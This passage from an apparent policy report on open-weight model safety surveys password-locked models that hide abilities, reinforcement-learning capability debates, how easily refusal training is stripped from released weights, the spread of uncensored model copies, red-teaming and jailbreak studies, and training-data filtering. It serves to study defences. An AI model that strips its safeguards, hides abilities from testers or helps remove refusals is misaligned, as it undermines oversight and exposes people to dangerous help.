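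Greenblatt and colleagues built models with passwords to simulate abilities that testers might miss. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. The program that brings out the ability is little more than the password, so the weights contain the ability even if nobody who downloads them knows the password. The experiments support this conclusion because, in programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used, so an ability could stay hidden if nobody can write good demonstrations of it.

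The definition does not account for how hard a program is to find. A random 128-bit password fits in 16 bytes but takes something like 10³⁸ guesses to discover. Similarly, a short adapter may have taken hundreds of thousands of training examples to make, but the definition counts only the adapter's size.

The definition also ignores computing time, which leads to a strange result for tasks with checkable answers. A short program can, in principle, find a proof of any provable theorem by generating every possible text and checking each one, though for any interesting theorem it would run far too long to be useful. Because the program is short, proving such theorems counts as a simple task by this definition, no weights contain much information about it, and a good mathematical model mainly saves time.

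These gaps matter because Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge open-weight releases. They write that if this value is low for an unsafe task, releasing the weights doesn't make that task easier. But a low value would not be very reassuring if the weights cut the work from centuries to an afternoon. A high value might not be alarming either, because it doesn't measure marginal risk, and an equally good model may already be public. They also acknowledge that C(T_δ) is difficult to estimate, so for now their suggestion is more useful as a way of thinking about releases than as a test.

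### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The best-developed version of this dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a major part of how developers make reasoning models. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. If this training only brings out what the base model could already do, anyone with the base weights has most of the reasoning model.

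Researchers usually investigate this by giving each model many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, its pass@64 is 47% and its pass@256 is 92%. Experimenters don't know the true success rate p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one correct answer.

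Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families and tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights, given no demonstrations in the prompt, solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

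A wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning to check whether it was guessing. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 5 of the 6 hardest it had solved from AIME 2024. The results were similar for programming, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass a set of tests.

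They also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. For an answer y₁, …, y_T to a problem x, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

and a low value means that the base model gave high probability to most of the tokens. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. From this, Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's repertoire. However, the test used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter most, as in the token-swapping experiment described earlier.

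Later work found more signs of surfacing. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training but right afterward. Even before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But these were easy problems, and the same study found that longer training also improved reasoning modestly, though it improved formatting much more.

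Critics object to both the measure and the inference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion weights outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This conflicts with what Yue's group found when they read a handful of solutions. Their check showed that the base model had at least one sound solution to most of the problems, but not that it found sound solutions as often as the trained model did.

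Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the model's chance of solving that problem on any one attempt is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 for the problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model stops solving some other problems. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

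They then designed a training method that focuses on problems the model hadn't yet solved. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53% to 63%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 rose by less than half a percentage point or not at all. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt will still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. For some of the newly solved problems, training may therefore have made rare successes common.

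A similar doubt applies to agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The trained model solved five that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same training questions reduced the total to 73, so the benefit probably came from practice rather than from more data. But on mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so chance may explain much of the gain of five. The starting model had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment is only weak evidence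 about base models.

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add something comes from experiments that control what the model has learned beforehand. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not on problems that pretraining already covered or that were much too hard. This makes sense for the hardest problems, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model from partway through pretraining, but only pass@1 when the model was first fine-tuned on solutions to the same problems. Thirty-two attempts is a low number, though, given that the base models in Yue's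 experiments sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

Part of the dispute is about how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability, and there is no natural cutoff. With enough attempts, even random weights would produce a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on 128 or 1,024 attempts being practical to run. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead counts a model as capable only if its success rate exceeds a set threshold, which excludes lucky hits. Raising the success rate p from one in a thousand to nine in ten creates an ability by that standard, but by the pass@1,024 standard it mostly makes an existing ability reliable. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what a user would have to do to get a correct answer.

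### Was it all in the base weights?

The claim is nearly true of facts. SmolLM3's developers used about 32 terabytes of text in the first stage of pretraining but only 150 gigabytes in post-training. Tuning can still add facts, and developers sometimes use it to pass on what a stronger model has learned. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base version however many attempts the two were given. Whatever it gained from that training came from DeepSeek-R1's weights rather than its own.

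The claim is also largely true of everyday abilities such as translation and school mathematics, where half a kilobyte of prompting produced most of the improvement. It is mostly false of dispositions, because a developer can give the same base weights quite different default behaviors.

For harder reasoning, what a user can get from base weights depends largely on whether they can recognise a correct answer. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also produces 255 wrong answers. If the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, a computer can discard the wrong answers in minutes, and the user gets nearly all of the ability that pass@256 measures. But checking a design for a bridge or a laboratory procedure may take as much expertise as producing it, or require a costly experiment. A tuned model that is right nine times out of ten gives a user who can't easily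 check answers something the base weights did not, even if the base model could have produced every one of those answers.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer and training runs that a university could afford. Yue's group left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would give a model abilities that its base version lacks. Leading developers now rely more on training after pretraining, so the base versions of their newest models may lack more of the finished models' abilities than these experiments suggest.

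## What safety fine-tuning is worth once weights are public

Developers who publish tuned weights usually put them through safety fine-tuning first. Strong evidence shows that anyone who holds the weights can easily remove the refusals this training adds. The refusals may still protect some people, even if they don't stop the people they are meant to stop, and a system prompt is a poor replacement for them.

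### How easily refusals come off

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the safeguards on open weights "relatively easy to remove", and attempts to build sturdier ones have had limited success. One is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose hazardous knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. They consider the technical defences for open weights immature. Tse and colleagues add that tests of these defences can make them look more durable than they are. Testers try only some attacks, while an attacker can keep trying until one works.

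Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much changes when the refusals go. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and they estimate what they call a model's effective dangerous capabilities as

accuracy × compliance

Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model helps with. For biology, the researchers measured it with 283 questions about biological weapons. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The test questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The safety gap is the difference in the product of compliance and accuracy between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

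Most of the Llama 3 models tested complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests as released, and with up to 95% after the safeguards were removed. Their accuracy hardly changed, so Meta's safety fine-tuning had reduced their compliance but left their knowledge intact.

Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both complied 95% of the time without safeguards, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give 0.52 and 0.81. As released, nearly all the models stayed below 0.05, except the 70-billion-weight model, which complied more often. The gap between the products with and without safeguards therefore widens with scale, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern. Someone who tested only the released versions would see almost no change from the smallest model to the largest, because the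 safeguards hide the increase.

The product is only a rough proxy for danger. The test offers four answers to each question, so a model that guessed at random and complied with everything would still score 0.25. Choosing the right answer about a virus is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also tested only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

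Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the refusals out of the weights instead had almost no effect on quality.

How much the fragility of safety fine-tuning matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its high capability thresholds. The safety gap can also be read as a measure of how much dangerous capability the refusals hold back. On that reading, safety fine-tuning does more good in a larger model, as long as nobody removes it.

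### Erosion without intent

Further training can also erode safety fine-tuning by accident. A company might train an open model on its own support tickets to match its house style, but Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's refusals. One likely reason is that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the opening words of an answer, so a small change there can turn a refusal into help.

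*Constitutional adapters* (2026) found a similar effect while testing a defence made of small add-ons that adjust a model's activations at every token. For comparison, the researchers also trained add-ons on a control set of text, and these made the model easier to attack.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hosting site Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning and another 16% to models derived by continued pretraining. These figures may include chat versions that developers made from their own base models, so they probably overstate how often outsiders retrain a model that already has safety fine-tuning. Still, they suggest that a developer can't assume most users will run its weights unchanged.

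Accidental erosion may be easier to fix than deliberate removal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) presents NEST, a training method that, among other benefits, helps safety behaviour survive harmless further training. In tests on three models, those trained with NEST were also less harmful under two kinds of adversarial prompt than those trained with a standard preference-training method. A safeguard that survives harmless training may still fail against someone who trains the model to defeat it, but it would help companies that retrain a model in good faith and never check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

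### Whom the default protects

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user by what they can do with a set of weights. The last column of this table adds the likely effect of the default refusals on each.

| User | What they can do | Likely effect of default refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software, and try published jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) or other ready-made tools | Large, unless they look for a way round |
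| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public tools | A short delay |
| Professional teams | Retrain the full model and build agents around it | Very small |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing power | None |

These categories describe users' ability, not their intent, and most ordinary users aren't attacking anything. They include a teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm and a small shop owner who installs a model to answer customers without thinking about safety. A removable safeguard works as well for them as a permanent one, because they don't remove it. It also stops people with a passing bad idea who would give up after one refusal.

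A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of harmful requests that people send to stripped models (those without their safeguards), c₀ the compliance rate of the intact model and c₁ that of a stripped one. The overall rate of harmful help is

(1 − s) · c₀ + s · c₁

If c₀ is 5% and c₁ is 95%, as in the biology tests, and 10% of harmful requests go to stripped models, the overall compliance rate is 14%. Without safety fine-tuning, the rate would be 95%, assuming the model complied as often as a stripped one. In this hypothetical case, safety fine-tuning still prevents most harmful answers, even though anyone with some skill can remove it.

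But the formula counts every harmful answer equally. That is a fair approximation for insults, harassment or bad advice to someone in distress, since many people could cause such harm casually and each case does limited damage. With biological weapons, nearly all the danger comes from a few people who would work at it for months. A refusal won't stop them, so s is close to 1 for their requests and the safeguard prevents very little. Safety fine-tuning of open weights is therefore more effective against common harms than against the rare catastrophic ones that worry governments most.

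### One stripped copy, many users

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safety fine-tuning and publish the resulting model for everyone else. The protection in the first row of the table therefore depends on how easily ordinary users can find and run such a copy.

Uncensored models are easy to find. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and March 2026 with their safeguards deliberately removed. It identified 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies in formats that run on consumer hardware. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere. Deleting an original has even less effect, because its copies are in other people's accounts.

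Removing safeguards has also become easier. Until late 2025, it required some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a developer published a tool that automates the process, and the number of new stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. One account used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. If this continues, someone may publish a stripped version of a new model soon after its release.

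The number of people who use these models is harder to estimate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. But one person can download a model many times, and a few popular models may account for most of the downloads. About 17% of the models carried a warning label under the site's content policy.

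10a Labs also looked for public programs that use stripped models and found 1,643. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or harm, and the largest category overall was general chatbots, at 37%. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the programs and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The search also missed private programs, which serious criminals probably use. The evidence of harm is stronger for image models. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

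Two findings suggest that stripped copies haven't yet made the default irrelevant. The number of new programs began to rise quickly in mid-2025, when stripped models became easy to install, and the number of stripped models surged several months later. People seem to use what is convenient, and for most people that is still the version the developer released. Stripped models also tend to be small, and 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which can run on a laptop. The largest open models need much more hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

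The hardware barrier is not dependable, though. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it through its own servers. Its customers need neither skill nor a powerful computer.

### Prompted and trained models under attack

URIAL's safety scores are limited evidence that a developer could skip safety fine-tuning and publish a good prompt with the weights instead. The scores came from a fixed set of requests, so they don't measure how the model responds when people who want something from it rephrase their request and try again.

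Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, ran a harder test at Anthropic. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They paid 324 crowdworkers to talk to an assistant and get it to say harmful things, without telling them which of four versions they were talking to:

- The plain version was a base model with one example conversation in its prompt, which was enough to make it act as an assistant.
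- The prompted version had Askell and colleagues' HHH prompt, with its 14 conversations.
- The filtered version generated 16 replies with the prompted model, and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful.
- The trained version had gone through reinforcement learning, with the same scoring model supplying the rewards.

Each version came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and continued with the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to get a harmful reply. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The scoring model also rated how harmful the assistant's replies were. The experiment produced 38,961 attacks.

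The HHH prompt made no discernible difference. Workers reported about as much success against the prompted model as against the plain one, and at 52 billion parameters the scoring model rated the plain version slightly less harmful. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had reduced toxic output on a fixed set of test prompts. They suggest those test prompts were less adversarial than a live conversation.

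The filtered version was the hardest to attack at every size, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive. The trained version became harder to attack as it grew, and at the largest size the scoring model rated it as harmless as the filtered one. It still had obvious weaknesses, such as producing offensive text when the researchers asked it to play a malevolent character.

The comparison probably makes the trained model look better than it is, because reinforcement learning had trained it to score well on the same model later used to help evaluate it. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. It was also hard to judge whether an attack had succeeded. When three reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, but the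 main results held when the researchers corrected for differences in skill.

URIAL's prompt includes an example of a refusal and the HHH prompt has none, so URIAL might resist attack better. Ganguli and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a prompt can do well on fixed tests but fail against people who adapt, and weaker evidence about how much better training is than prompting.

Later experiments suggest that a prompt is more useful as an addition to training than as a replacement for it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) attacked the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 under different system prompts and measured the share of attacks that two automated judges counted as successful.

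| System prompt | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Stresses helpfulness | 82% | 93% |
| Stresses safety and helpfulness | 51% | 74% |

The safety prompt helped a lot, but at least about half of the attacks still succeeded. The prompt made the model refuse harmless questions that looked dangerous, so it has since been retired. The first row is also a caution about training. Without a system prompt, nearly every attack worked, even though the model had gone through safety fine-tuning and nobody had changed its weights.

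Prompts also become less effective as a conversation grows. *Constitutional adapters* found that a system prompt defended a model about as well as the best alternatives when the context was short. As the researchers padded the context with more text, the protection shrank, until the model did worse than it did with the same padding and no system prompt. Defences that acted on the model's activations at every token held up. Safety fine-tuning also acts at every token, since it is in the weights, but earlier work cited in the paper found that long harmless contexts can erode trained safety behaviour too. Prompts are therefore least reliable for agents, which often work through very long contexts and could do the most damage if the prompt fails.

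Even a perfect prompt would protect people only if whoever runs the model includes it, and a shop owner who never thinks about safety may leave it out.

### The same tuning on a developer's server

Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards into four groups: limiting what a model knows, training it to refuse, controlling its inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use it. A developer that hosts its model can do all four, but one that publishes the weights can no longer enforce the last two.

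Extra layers make imperfect refusals more useful. Suppose that a trained model wrongly helps with 10% of harmful requests, and that a filter misses 10% of the harmful replies. If the two fail independently, only 1% get through. With open weights the user can switch the filter off, so the rate goes back to 10% even before anyone tampers with the model. (These figures are invented, and in practice the layers don't fail independently, because a cleverly disguised request may fool both.)

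The filtered model in Anthropic's experiment is an example of protection that users can bypass once the weights are public. It did better than the prompted model only because it generated 16 replies and a second model chose among them. A host can apply this filter for every user, but someone who downloads both models can skip the second one and read all 16 replies.

Hosts can also limit how many times someone can try to get past a model's safeguards. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that attackers succeed against major models about half the time when they have ten attempts, although the rate has been falling. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, this would imply a success rate of about 6.7% for one attempt and 99.9% for 100. A host may notice a hundred suspicious requests and close the account. With downloaded weights, the attacker can run a hundred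 thousand attempts in private, so a refusal that looks robust in a short test gives little protection.

Safety tuning can also be removed from a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But a developer can change or withdraw such a service, and the altered copy stays on its servers. Someone who removes the protections from open weights can publish the altered model.

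The same safety fine-tuning therefore protects an open model less than a hosted one, but it makes up a larger share of whatever protection the open model has.

### What stays with the weights

Tse and colleagues write that, after release, "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". A small company in a country where the developer has no staff gets the model's trained refusals without signing a contract or installing a filter. If the company builds a product on the model, its customers get them too. A developer that also hosts the model needs the tuning for its own service anyway, so the extra cost is low.

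The sentence is slightly too strong, because developers can publish filters with the weights. Tse and colleagues themselves say that these filters help prevent accidental misuse and give other companies a starting point for their own safety systems. But someone has to install the filters, whereas the refusals trained into the model work by default until someone removes them, which matters most for people who give safety little thought.

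Too many refusals can defeat the purpose of safety fine-tuning by driving users to copies of the model with the refusals removed. A novelist whose model won't help with a murder mystery has a good reason to look for such a copy. Many of the programs that 10a Labs found were general chatbots, which suggests that many people who want fewer refusals have ordinary purposes, though it doesn't show why they chose those models. A developer who trains a model to refuse only what is clearly harmful will probably keep more users on the protected version.

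Safety fine-tuning can also do harm if people expect too much of it. A developer whose model refuses 95% of dangerous requests might conclude that the weights are safe to publish, but the refusal rate is almost no help in predicting what a professional team could do with them. Tse and colleagues recommend treating estimates of the remaining risk as more uncertain for open weights than for a hosted model, because nobody knows how long the effects of the training will last. For severe harms, it is safer to assume that the training will have no lasting effect.

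Gaps in a model's knowledge stay with its weights, as refusals do. A skilled developer can remove the refusals in an afternoon, but teaching the model dangerous material that was never in its training text is harder.

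## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something, neither demonstrations nor removing its refusals can bring it out. Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning hazardous material by removing it from the training text. Bengio and colleagues give virology papers as an example of what a developer might remove, since a model trained on them may be better at helping with harmful work in biology.

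Many developers already filter their training text, but often for reasons other than removing dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms to the future. Developers of models trained on DNA or protein sequences have been more specific about what they remove. The training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had previously tested how well this protection survives if users retrain such models.

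### A filter in two stages

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most thorough public tests of filtering training data for language models. They used a two-stage filter to try to keep models ignorant of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells that don't divide.

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the relevant subjects. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set.
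2. A small classifier reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it is hazardous. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, including ordinary biology texts, so that it wouldn't flag every mention of a pathogen. The filter drops documents that score above a set threshold and keeps the rest.

Most documents never reach the classifier, so running it took only 0.83% as much computation as training a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

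O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with more science and more instruction data. One model had no filtering. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining text as the strong filter model, but the researchers applied both stages of the filter to its midtraining documents, which removed only 5% of them. They repeated some of the filtered models' text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

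### Testing for ignorance

A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, the standard test of this kind of biology, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second test, they showed the model each possible answer separately and counted the one with the lowest perplexity, corrected for length, as the model's choice.

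On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but another defence, circuit breaking, lowered those scores further. Circuit breaking is training after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text and is meant to leave them unchanged otherwise.

The researchers also put 16 worked questions and answers from the same field in the prompt. This attack matters most for the argument about base models because it uses demonstrations to draw out whatever the weights contain. The filtered models resisted this attack better than the unfiltered one, especially when they couldn't compare answers. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering, and the two together worked better than either alone.

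Filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' other abilities. The tests covered everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension, and 53 school and university subjects outside the filtered area. But these models are weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. Losing 8% of the training documents might affect a frontier model more.

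### Teaching the model what it missed

Anyone with the weights can try to put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their models on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the blocklist. They made two passes through the documents, totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end.

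Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the dangerous knowledge, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training. So a company that retrains a filtered model on its own documents is unlikely to restore that knowledge by mistake, though it might accidentally undo a model's training to refuse.

Running 10,000 steps would not delay a deliberate attacker much, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and they suggest that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP documents and tests cost over $200,000 to create, even though they are fairly harmless. But a filter also identifies the material it removes, and that material would give an attacker a useful starting point. As a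 precaution, the researchers did not release what their filter removed.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a finer filter works better. A news report about the war in Syria may contain two sentences about a skin disease. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole report, while a token filter can hide just those sentences. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and measured how far filtering had set them back:

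slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, L is its average prediction error on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The output of one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

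The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. But a larger model may also learn more from each hazardous document the filters miss, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models will need stricter filters.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how quickly someone can teach the model what it missed. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then been made to unlearn it. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for a document filter. The two studies differ in subject, model size, measure of success and the defence they compared filtering with,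 so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

Researchers have also tried to make relearning harder than filtering alone does. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on versions of their hazardous documents rewritten to contain false biology, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised scores on the biology tests. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with medical knowledge. They filtered the training text and also interrupted normal training with steps that push the weights the opposite way, making the unwanted text less probable. Their model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

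### Hazardous information in the prompt

A user who can't get a fact out of the weights may be able to put it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Each model answered them once without the abstract and once with it.

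The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it. A user who finds the missing text can make up for much of the gap by putting it in the prompt.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using hazardous passages, even passages that contained the answer. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, all of their defences failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

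How much this matters depends on what the user finds difficult. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, the user could have found it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a project that draws on dozens of papers, where the hard part may be choosing the relevant ones, reconciling them and filling in steps they leave out. An agent with a search tool could do some of that work, and recent models can read many papers at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, enough for roughly a hundred papers.

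The open-book test doesn't measure how well a filtered model would combine information from several papers, because each answer was in a single abstract. A model with no background in the subject might misread specialist papers or miss a conflict between two of them. If so, filtering would still hinder a user who has all the right documents. To find out, researchers would have to give filtered and unfiltered models the same papers and a task that requires combining them.

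This weakness can be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users.

### Technical knowledge and attitudes

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from one of the projects, filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning, and a prompt full of bad examples still worked against them.

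They suspect the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily work it out. Being rude, by contrast, takes no special knowledge. A model can learn insults from novels and court reports, and a few demonstrations are enough to show it that the current writer uses them.

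Keeping a model ignorant of bad behaviour may also make it worse at declining toxic requests, since it has to recognise them first. Rathi and Radford found the opposite when they applied their token filter to a technical subject, medicine. They trained models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused unseen health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. They explain that it only had to tell familiar vocabulary from unfamiliar vocabulary. Toxic requests mostly use familiar words, so a model can't use this shortcut to recognise them.

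The result did not extend to the document-filtered model, which refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Even the token-filtered models were poor at telling one part of medicine from another, so a developer who wanted a model to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease would need another method.

Adding training text may shape a model's attitudes better than removing it, as it did when Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI. However, a prompt can still steer such a model toward other attitudes.

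Filtering technical material doesn't always work either. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's study of worst-case risks found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They think the results may depend on details of how a developer filters, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how much computation they used to find it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a filter failed because it missed too many documents or because removing the right ones made no difference.

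The breadth of the material removed may matter too. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, while removing a niche topic does not. This may be because a model can reconstruct much of a niche topic from the surrounding field. If so, a developer would have to remove a lot of legitimate science to be sure of removing a small dangerous part. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains how the company decides whether to release its models, calls the use of data curation against specialised dangerous abilities "an active research question".

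### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of security data

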